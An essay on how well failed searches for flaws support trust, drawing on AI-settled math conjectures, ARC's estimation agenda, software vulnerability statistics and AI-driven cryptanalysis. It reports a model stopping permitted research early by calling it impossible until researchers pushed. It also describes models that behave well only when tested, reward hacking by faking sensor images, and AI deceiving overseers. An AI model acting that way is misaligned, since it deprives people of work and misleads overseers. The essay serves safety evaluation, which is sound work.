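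On December 4, 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the *smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture*. Mathematicians say two spaces match loosely if a reversible, continuous function pairs their points, and strictly if the function and its inverse are also smooth. For example, y = x³ is smooth and reversible, but its inverse, the cube root, is not smooth because it has no finite slope at zero. The conjecture said that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere loosely also matches it strictly. Mathematicians tried for decades to construct an exception, but none was accepted, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026).

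Constructing a space is only half of such a search. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that proving a space is a counterexample requires ruling out every possible smooth match. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly. Without a suitable invariant, someone could construct the right space and not know it.

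But people had developed much of what they needed. OpenAI's model gave two proofs, and one of them follows a program that Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, describes helping to develop as a research mathematician. Its central tool appeared in a 2022 paper. This suggests that people could have found the exotic spheres by searching further with the tools they had.

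For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, the failure to find a counterexample pointed to the right answer. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. One zero off the line would have refuted the hypothesis, but nobody ever found one. Mathematicians also tried for more than 160 years to prove it, without success (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof produced with Claude.

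The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean code. Within about a day, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. No one has a version that people can read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can recognize a solution that they could not have found and can't follow, because they know exactly what it has to prove. Designers of safety proposals seldom have such an exact statement of what they need to prove. A proof checker can confirm that a program meets a written condition, but the condition may leave a loophole.

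Four of these six conjectures were false, but we can't use that fraction to estimate how often human searches fail, because the list includes only famous problems that AI has settled. It leaves out problems that are still open and the many that mathematicians settled without AI. The failure to find counterexamples was evidence for the conjectures, but mathematicians had also failed to find proofs, which was evidence against them. The evidence is similarly mixed for a safety proposal that nobody has broken or proved safe. Cryptographers rely on years of failed attacks as evidence that a cipher is secure, but they have a long record of which ciphers were broken and how.

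### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Testing a trained model on examples has much the same weakness as a human search for loopholes. A model that does something catastrophic on one input in a million will pass a test of a thousand random inputs 99.9% of the time. If the model can recognize when it is being tested, it might pass any number of tests by behaving well only during them.

Researchers at ARC are looking for a method that doesn't depend on seeing or imagining a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a member of ARC, describes the plan. Developers would record each piece of structure a model acquires during training. They would use this record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model until the estimate was low enough.

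The estimate has to be *mechanistic*. ARC has no precise definition of this term, but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. If a model does well on 100 random inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't conclude that it does well on average. The rule also applies to the model's parts, so if two neurons are active together on 100 inputs, the estimator can't conclude that they generally are.

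One example concerns the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Score a number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and try to estimate the average score. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers at random and their scores add up to 40. The usual estimate is

40 / 1,000 = 0.04,

which assumes that the other billion numbers resemble these. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the two kinds balance and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's. The 1,000 checks then change the estimate only by their own small share of the total:

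40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better here. But it could be badly wrong if the scores were related in a way the estimator didn't account for. ARC answers that such an error would have a structural reason, which someone could find and give to the estimator as advice. ARC hopes this is true in general, but nobody has proved it.

So far the method works on multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random weights. ARC's algorithm estimates such a network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than running the network on sampled inputs. It follows the distribution of activity from one layer to the next, using summary statistics such as the mean and variance. The guarantee covers the average error over many random networks, not the error for each one. Random networks have also learned nothing, so this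 success is still far from detecting a rare and dangerous behavior produced by training.

Trained networks are harder to analyze because their structure can be hidden. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the finished code would reveal more than its inputs and outputs do. A trained model might in principle be just as opaque, so ARC wants to watch the training instead of examining only the result.

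Another gap is knowing what inputs a model receives in real use. No analysis of a model can reveal how often people ask it for help with homework, so someone has to measure that. ARC accepts sampling for facts about the world, on the grounds that training may have shaped the model to fool people but nothing has shaped the world to do so. ARC has spent little time on this problem so far.

The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad. The ARC researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. An estimator might flag a failure nobody had imagined, but only if the function scored it as bad. If the SmartVault's score were based on its camera image, a plan that faked the image would still score well.

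ARC would like to catch such plans by detecting when a result looks good for the wrong reasons. The researcher thinks this would solve both reward hacking and deception by AI systems, but says nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise conjecture. Even on the more basic task of turning a network's structure into useful advice, ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example. The researcher writes that finding good examples in simple models would be a huge win, but continued failure to find any "will be a huge red flag".

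## Estimating flaws nobody has found: software security

Software engineers also try to estimate failures that nobody has seen, but their method is simpler than ARC's. They use the flaws people have found to calculate how many are probably left. Decades of records help show how well these calculations work. In 2026, an AI model also searched code that people had been checking for years.

### Counting what is missing

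*Capture–recapture* comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see what share of a new catch has marks. The reasoning also works for two teams that search a program separately. Suppose team A finds 40 flaws and team B finds 50, with 20 on both lists. Team B found half of team A's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, the total is about

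40 × 50 / 20 = 100.

Together the teams have found 70 different flaws, so about 30 remain. The overlap also makes it possible to estimate *d* without planting flaws, where *d* is the chance that a search finds a flaw that people are able to find. The estimate is 50% for team B and 40% for team A.

The formula fails when two searchers find nothing in common. The report that introduced the SmartVault imagines a hundred weaknesses in its cameras, of which one person thinks of three and another thinks of three different ones. Capture–recapture would then divide 3 × 3 by zero. For small samples, statisticians use Chapman's version,

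(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each searcher found and m is the overlap. For the two teams it gives 99, almost the same as before. For the two people it gives

4 × 4 / 1 − 1 = 15,

although there are really 100 weaknesses. The formula can never give more than 15 for two lists of three, even if there are a million weaknesses. If both people picked their three at random, they would have none in common 91% of the time if there were 100 weaknesses, and 48% of the time if there were only 15. The lack of overlap is therefore weak evidence about the total.

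Another method estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that this chance is roughly the share of reports describing flaws that have been reported only once. If 30 of 200 bug reports describe a flaw that no other report mentions, there is about a 15% chance that the next report will describe a new one. Each of the six ideas about the cameras turned up only once, so the *Good–Turing estimate* is 100%. This is a better warning than the earlier estimate of 15, though it doesn't show how many weaknesses remain or how serious they are.

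When tests have found no failures at all, engineers can use the *rule of three*. If a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, it passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5% once p is larger than about

3 / n.

After a thousand tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the program fails on no more than 0.3% of inputs like those tested. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure.

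All these methods assume that the next searcher will draw from the same pool of flaws in the same way as earlier searchers did. Suppose a program has 80 easy flaws and 920 hard ones, and two teams each find 40 of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. The teams will have about 20 flaws in common, so capture–recapture will give a total of about 80, which is the number of easy flaws and leaves out all the hard ones. The overlap gives an estimate of *d*, but not of the chance that a flaw is of a kind people can find.

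The estimate can also be too high. If two teams divide a program between them, they will find no flaws in common, however few there are. Real searchers may be more alike than this. In a 2004 mailing-list thread, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, one participant argued that people experienced in a field tend to think alike and so should find similar bugs. Eric Rescorla, whose paper had started the argument, denied that this followed.

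### Whether flaws run out

If people keep finding and fixing the flaws in one version of a program, they should find fewer as time goes on. The speed of the decline then suggests how many remain. In a common model, people find flaws at the rate

N × b × e^(−bt),

where N is the total number of flaws, t is the time since release, and b measures how quickly people find them.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla used a public database to look for a decline in the rate at which people found flaws. Four program versions, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, showed no clear downward trend. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Fitting a curve to all 1,391 flaws together did show a decline and implied a total of 1,521, which would mean people had already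 found about nine in ten. But the data covered only a few years, so newer programs could not yet contain old flaws, and this made the decline look steeper than it was. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out that finding flaws barely reduced the number left.

The model assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next, which Rescorla acknowledged probably isn't quite true. Two people sometimes find the same flaw, which would almost never happen if the supply were practically endless. Perhaps some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while a large stock of others hardly shrinks.

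Two years later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did find a decline. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority, and traced each flaw back to the version that introduced it. People reported 140 flaws between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of them had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Only one of seven statistical models predicted the data well enough, and it estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42 still to be found.

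People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the old flaws, which was slow for software that had been examined so carefully. Ozment had expected a faster decline in an earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, but more data showed that the decline started later and was slower. The trend lasted, though. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD until 2020 and the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020, and concluded that both became less vulnerable with time.

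A falling number of reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter warned that bug reports don't record how many people searched, how long they spent or how skilled they were. More thorough searching can make a program's record look worse, as happened with OpenSSL, a program that protected much of the web's traffic. In 2014, two groups discovered a serious flaw in it called Heartbleed. The project then put far more work into security, and by the end of 2016 developers had found and fixed 91 flaws.

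### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Governments that keep software flaws secret for spying want to know how soon someone else will find them. Researchers have therefore directly measured how often different people find the same flaws, and in 2017 two groups published quite different results.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 attack programs that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that in a typical year outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in such a stockpile, and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to the developers of four programs:

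| Program | Period | Serious flaws | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

Herr and Schneier's first figures were higher, at 15–20% according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), they explained that they had relied on labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of the "duplicates" were reports that Google's own testing software had filed automatically, or repeated reports from the same person, so they weren't cases of two searchers finding the same flaw independently.

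Part of the remaining gap comes from what each group counted. The RAND flaws came from skilled attackers who had chosen them for use, while the other set included any serious flaw that someone had reported to a developer. More people probably find the easier flaws. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programs for bug hunters, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws in its programs but 28.1% of those one severity level down.

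The method of calculation also matters. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a flaw stays secret for 6.9 years on average, using a survival model with a constant risk of discovery. This implies that people discover about 13% of secret flaws each year, which is much closer to the other study's figure. The lower rate of 5.76% is a median over separate years, and its calculation included flaws that had disappeared when developers rewrote the code and some of uncertain status, all of which the survival model excluded.

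Both studies miss some rediscoveries. Once developers fix a flaw, people have little reason to report it again. OpenSSL's records also credit only one of the two discoverers of Heartbleed. Some of the rediscoveries the studies do count may not be independent, because a public discovery shows other people where to look. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original report.

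Despite these problems, the rates suggest that people were far from finding all the flaws. Of the 1,798 Chrome flaws, 1,603 had each been reported by only one person or team. If exactly two had reported each of the others, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 80% of new reports would describe a new flaw. The true figure was probably lower, since fixing a flaw cuts off further reports of it. In the RAND data, the public found about 40% of the flaws behind the private group's attacks over 14 years, so even a long public search missed most of the flaws one skilled team knew about.

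### A new kind of searcher

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and a plan to give selected organizations access to it for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a flaw (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). The model typically read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to check.

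The oldest flaw they described had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. They found it in a set of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

A flaw of that age entered the code between spring 1998 and spring 1999, so it was there for nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. It is consistent with their estimate, which left about a third of the old flaws undiscovered. It may also have arrived just after the version they used as their starting point. Still, it shows how long a flaw could remain undiscovered in software known for its security.

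The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without revealing the flaw. If we treat these as independent random tests, then by the rule of three at most about six in ten million would have exposed it. That estimate may well have been correct for such tests, but it gave no protection against a searcher that could read the code. The flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to use in an attack. Their search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and also found several other important flaws.

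Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, would have been a poor guide to what Mythos Preview could do. Carlini and colleagues ran both models on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs and graded the worst failure each could cause. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 failures in the two mildest categories, compared with 595 for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview also took complete control of the program, the most severe category, ten times, which Opus 4.6 never did. When the models tried to build attacks from known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, compared with 181 successes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos Preview for this and attributed the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

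These runs can't provide a capture–recapture estimate. The researchers told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, to avoid hundreds of reports of the same flaw. This made the search more efficient but removed most of the overlap needed to estimate how many flaws it missed.

### How many findings were real

When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, so outsiders could check very little. The main early evidence came from experts Anthropic had hired to review 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the remaining reports were similar, the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of other serious ones.

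This extrapolation also assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones people have checked. The experts received the flaws that seemed most severe, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the others. It is stronger evidence for memory errors, which Carlini and colleagues concentrated on, because standard software can confirm that such an error occurs. All 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had earlier sent to Firefox's developers were real.

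By the autumn, Anthropic had published many more figures. The security company VulnCheck summarized them in September, in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and again in November, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
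| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

VulnCheck mainly criticized Anthropic for adding nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. It also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings were real, because it was unclear how that figure accounted for duplicates and withdrawn reports. VulnCheck knew of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had used.

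The small number of fixes is weak evidence that the flaws were false, because developers need time to examine and repair each one. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that the public figures cover only open-source projects, so they leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. It also compares VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's data and concludes that some of the criticism was justified and some rested on a misreading.

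Results vary widely between projects. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analyzing software. The reports included instructions for reproducing each problem, and the maintainer spotted no false positives. The difference may partly reflect different standards, because a developer can agree that a bug is real but deny that it threatens security.

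The radare2 case is also some evidence that different AI systems find different flaws. Its maintainer had already used an OpenAI tool earlier in the year and fixed everything it found, but the second system still found more than would be expected if the two searched in exactly the same way. New code, or the instructions the maintainer wrote for the scanner, may explain some of the difference.

According to pancake, Firefox 150, released in April 2026, included 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos had found. Herr and colleagues counted 472 serious flaws in their Firefox data for 2012 to 2016. The 271 may not all have been as serious, but that is still a remarkable number for one release of a browser that had been getting safer by the usual measure.

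### Which estimates survived

The overlap rates are still reasonable measurements of how often human searchers found the same flaws with the tools of their time. The decline Ozment and Schechter reported also still holds. The several dozen other findings in OpenBSD can't test their estimate of 42 remaining old flaws, because the model searched the 2026 version, which includes decades of newer code.

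A declining number of reports does not show that few flaws are left for anyone to find. The 2026 findings fit better with Rescorla's suggestion that there is a large stock of flaws that ordinary searching hardly touches. That suggestion fits less well with Rescorla's own model, which treats all the flaws as equally easy to find.

The estimates could have served as lower limits. When some flaws are harder to find than others, capture–recapture usually underestimates the total, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. An engineer who read "about 30 flaws remain" as "at least 30 remain" would usually have been safe from this error, but it could have misled one who used the estimate to decide that the program was nearly secure.

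### From software to safety proposals

Software and safety proposals both contain unintended options that searchers can miss for years, and a better searcher may find them with a method earlier searchers didn't use. Software is in some ways the easier case, because people have searched major programs for decades, often for money, and have far more experience with programs than with plans for controlling advanced AI. If a cheap search by a new model could still find thousands of flaws in those programs, surviving a few years of criticism from a small community is not a strong reason to trust a safety proposal.

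But an operating system has many more places for a mistake than the rules of a debate between two AI systems. OpenBSD contained over 20 million lines of code in 2005, with about one reported flaw for every 150,000 lines. The debate rules can fit on a page, so people may be able to check them much more thoroughly. This advantage does not extend to the trained models that follow the rules, which are large and much harder to read than ordinary code.

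A loophole in a proposal is also harder to confirm than a software flaw. A program that detects memory errors can show whether a suspected software flaw is real, often within minutes. A critic who describes how a future AI might deceive its overseers usually can't test the scenario, so a stronger searcher might produce thousands of suspected loopholes that nobody can confirm or rule out.

Even counting loopholes requires judgment. Ozment and Schechter grouped closely related flaws reported within a few days of each other, because counting them separately would have distorted their statistics. Critics of a safety proposal would have to decide whether two ways of fooling a camera are one loophole or two, and their answer could greatly change the estimate.

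Designers could still ask two teams to list the loopholes in a proposal independently, and then compare the lists. If the lists had little in common, that would be a good reason to expect more loopholes. Nearly identical lists would be more reassuring if the teams, unlike the entrants in ARC's contest, had not started from the same report.

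## Cryptography, where years of failed attack count as evidence

Cryptographers trust some ciphers mainly because many people have tried to break them and failed. A *cipher* scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret key can read it. An attacker can try every key, so designers make the number of keys too large for that to be practical. But nobody has proved that there is no faster method of breaking the ciphers in everyday use. A general proof would have to settle P versus NP, an open question about whether finding solutions to certain problems is much harder than checking them.

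### How a cipher earns trust

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a public contest to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher of its kind, and adopted it in 2001. Entrants published their designs in full, and each team had a reason to attack its rivals. NIST has since spent nearly a decade using the same public process to choose *post-quantum* schemes, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Breaking a well-known scheme makes a cryptographer's reputation, so people keep trying after the contest ends.

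Cryptographers also agree fairly well on what counts as a break. Designers state how much work an attack should take, and any attack that takes less counts as a break, even if nobody could carry it out. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, calls this bar "infamously low". The low bar makes failed attacks more informative, because researchers publish small advances as well as complete breaks.

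AES with a 128-bit key scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers test attacks on versions with fewer. One attack works on the seven-round version, but the attacker needs the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages they choose. This is infeasible in practice, but it gives cryptographers an idea of how far their methods are from threatening the full cipher. An engineer who searches a program and finds no flaws has no comparable measure of how close they came to finding one.

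### Showing what you have broken

Schneier warns that anyone can invent a security system they can't break themselves, and he demands that people who vouch for a system first show what they have broken. A record of successful attacks is some evidence that they would have noticed a flaw.

Arbital's *Show me what you've broken* applies this advice to AI alignment, telling people who want to demonstrate competence to expose flaws in existing proposals before they try to solve whole problems themselves. A commenter objected that modern cryptography doesn't work this way, except perhaps in cipher design, where "we couldn't break it" is generally the best result anyone can hope for. In the rest of cryptography, and in alignment, the commenter said, "we can say much more". Someone replied that breaking a widely used system earns great prestige throughout computer security, and asked what else Schneier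 could have meant.

The reply is about how people prove their skill, while the objection is about what kind of evidence can support a design, so they partly address different questions. The objection is right about much of cryptography, where designers can offer a certain kind of proof. But it is too generous to alignment, where most proposals come with no proof at all and the theorems about debate are an exception.

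### What a security reduction adds

A *security reduction* is a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem. If the problem is too hard to solve, the scheme is safe.

Michael Rabin gave a classic example in 1979. Let N be the product of two secret primes, say 77, and suppose that breaking the scheme means finding square roots when only the remainder after division by N counts. You pick 9 and square it to get 81, which leaves a remainder of 4. You then ask the attacker for a square root of 4. There are four possible answers, 2, 9, 68 and 75, and the attacker can't tell which one you started from. If the answer is 2, you calculate

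9 − 2 = 7,

which is one of the secret primes. The answer 75 works too, because 75 − 9 = 66 shares the factor 11 with 77. The other two answers reveal nothing, so each attempt succeeds half the time. Anyone who can reliably find these roots can therefore factor N, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer when N has many hundreds of digits.

Such a proof covers every attack, including those nobody has thought of. But it only moves the need for evidence from the scheme to the problem, and people believe the problem is hard because they have failed to solve it. This is still useful, because many schemes can rely on the same few problems, and researchers can concentrate on those.

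Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standardized scheme. An algorithm may be faster than expected only for enormous problems that no scheme uses.

### Two schemes that survived for years

SIKE, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum contest, relied on secret maps between elliptic curves, an approach that dates from 2011. Specialists studied it for more than a decade without finding a serious weakness. In 2022 the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found an attack that broke SIKE completely in an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). SIKE required users to publish where their secret maps sent certain points, and Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret from this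 information.

People could therefore have found the flaw all along, but any given search was unlikely to find it because few searchers connected the theorem with the scheme. A reduction did not protect SIKE either, because the problem that SIKE relied on turned out to be easy.

Attackers showed that several candidates in the contest besides SIKE were insecure. These failures are a reason to trust the candidates that survived, because they show that the review regularly catches bad designs. But catching one can take a long time, as it did with SIKE.

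HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. HAWK hides a secret transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but they had not shown whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. The model found one, although one of its copies had rejected the idea as infeasible. Another copy pursued it, and the two eventually agreed that it worked.

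According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers. They expected breaking it to take about 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new attack takes about 2³⁸, or 67 million times fewer. The attack is still impractical against the larger versions intended for real use, but those would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had claimed. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team, using GPT-5.6, attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method. NIST later dropped HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026).

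Van Gent and Pulles had come within a step of finding the attack, so humans could probably have found it, and two years of review was a weaker test than it sounded.

### The lattice results of November 2026

Two of NIST's post-quantum standards also rely on lattices. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare. ML-DSA is for digital signatures. Both use versions of a problem called *learning with errors*, in which someone chooses a list of secret numbers and publishes many equations about them, each slightly wrong. Anyone could solve exact equations with school algebra, but here each step of the algebra combines the errors until they hide the answer. Recovering the secret amounts to finding the lattice point closest to a given point.

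The standards use *structured* lattices to save space. In an unstructured lattice, equations with 256 unknowns might need a table of 256 × 256 = 65,536 random coefficients. In a structured one, each row of the table is a shifted copy of the first, with some signs changed, so 256 coefficients are enough. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the best practical attacks do not use this pattern. Cryptographers had assumed that the pattern gave attackers no real help.

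On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does exploit the pattern. An internal research version of Claude had found it. If n is the size of each structured block and the number of blocks is fixed, the running time grows roughly as

n^(c log n),

where c is some constant. This is called *quasi-polynomial* time. It grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. The constant matters a great deal in practice. Suppose that an older attack takes 2ⁿ steps, and that the new one has c = 16, with logarithms in base 2. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

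| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

The new attack has an advantage only when the blocks are large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of size 256, and their more secure versions use more blocks of the same size.

Anthropic gave drafts of the papers to the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks before publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers, published its assessment on the same day as the papers. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations, and even those are far beyond practical reach. The panel recommended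 continuing the move to post-quantum schemes. It also thought it reasonable to expect the attack to improve in the near future, and left open whether improvements would ever threaten the standards.

On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security" of its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to adopt them faster and said it was prudent and urgent for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections as AI tools improve. Anthropic was slightly more cautious, saying the findings lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and were "a limited signal" that someone might later find weaknesses.

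Researchers had already studied this area. Work going back to Oded Regev in 2002 connects learning with errors to the *dihedral coset problem*, the problem of recovering a hidden shift from a set of quantum states. This reduction helps the attacker, because a good enough quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem would also solve learning with errors. *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) solves a variant in quasi-polynomial time, but its algorithm needs more quantum states than the known reductions supply.

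In 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time algorithm for the dihedral coset problem itself. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) describes how three researchers refuted it that August. They proved that Simon's algorithm discards so much information that no change to the analysis could make it work. Such a proof is stronger evidence than an ordinary failed attack because it rules out a method rather than a single attempt. This research activity also makes it unlikely that people missed the structured-lattice attack for lack of interest.

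### What the model failed to find

Anthropic also reported that its search found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Three of its four papers strengthened the theory behind lattice cryptography, especially the unstructured kind. The Cryptography Incident Review Group considered these results "meaningful evidence" that mainstream unstructured schemes can withstand quantum computers.

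Unlike the new theory, the failed search is evidence whose weight depends on how well the model searched. Schneier's test counts in the search's favor. The model had just found a new attack on structured lattices, so its failure on unstructured ones is more informative than the failure of a searcher with no such record. But the successful attack exploits a pattern that unstructured lattices lack, and a searcher who is good at finding and using such patterns may have no special skill at attacking lattices without them.

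It also matters how hard the model tried. When Anthropic's researchers first asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best attacks on AES, it insisted that this was impossible. After one early run, it explained that "it found nothing because there's nothing easy to find". A researcher replied that models tend to assume the task is impossible and so don't try. The model then redesigned its own setup to look for new ideas. After a few more messages telling it to aim higher and not to switch to another cipher, it found a way to make the attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster. Anyone who had stopped after the first runs would have treated a failed search by a very capable system as stronger evidence of security than it was.

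The review group asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Cryptographers could use this information to begin to estimate the chance that a search would have found an attack. Otherwise, "the model found nothing" could describe a few hours of half-hearted work or months of determined effort.

Outsiders also can't assume that a company that has reported no weaknesses has found none. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but the agencies did not consider these an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses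 "have always existed", don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods.

Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, concludes that "our systems are less secure than we expected". The statement supports that, but it omits which systems are affected and how much work an attack would take, so outsiders can't judge how misleading the earlier evidence was. The weakness could be like the one in SIKE, or it could only slightly reduce the work of an attack that remains impractical.

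### The same conditions in AI safety

Failed attacks on a cipher are informative because of how cryptographers work. Few of the same conditions hold for a typical AI safety proposal:

| Condition | Ciphers | A typical AI safety proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can study exactly what people will use | Designers publish the whole algorithm | The proposal describes a method, and the model it would produce doesn't exist yet |
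| People agree on what counts as a break | Any attack cheaper than the designers claimed | Critics and designers often disagree about whether a scenario counts |
| Attackers can test their ideas | Often, on short keys or fewer rounds | Seldom, if the attack needs a superhuman system |
| Partial breaks show how close attackers are | Seven rounds out of ten | Failures in smaller models, which may not carry over |
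| Many skilled people gain by breaking it | Contests and reputations reward them | A small community does most of the work |
| Reviewers are as capable as the attackers to come | Roughly true until AI systems joined in | False for any plan to control superhuman AI |

Designers could improve some of these. The SmartVault report set strict rules for what counted as a break, and the debate team tested its own rules on puzzles with known answers. Sponsors could also pay more for attacks. ARC's contest rewarded people mainly for new proposals, and ARC did most of the breaking itself, so the contest was more like a competition for cipher designers than one for codebreakers.

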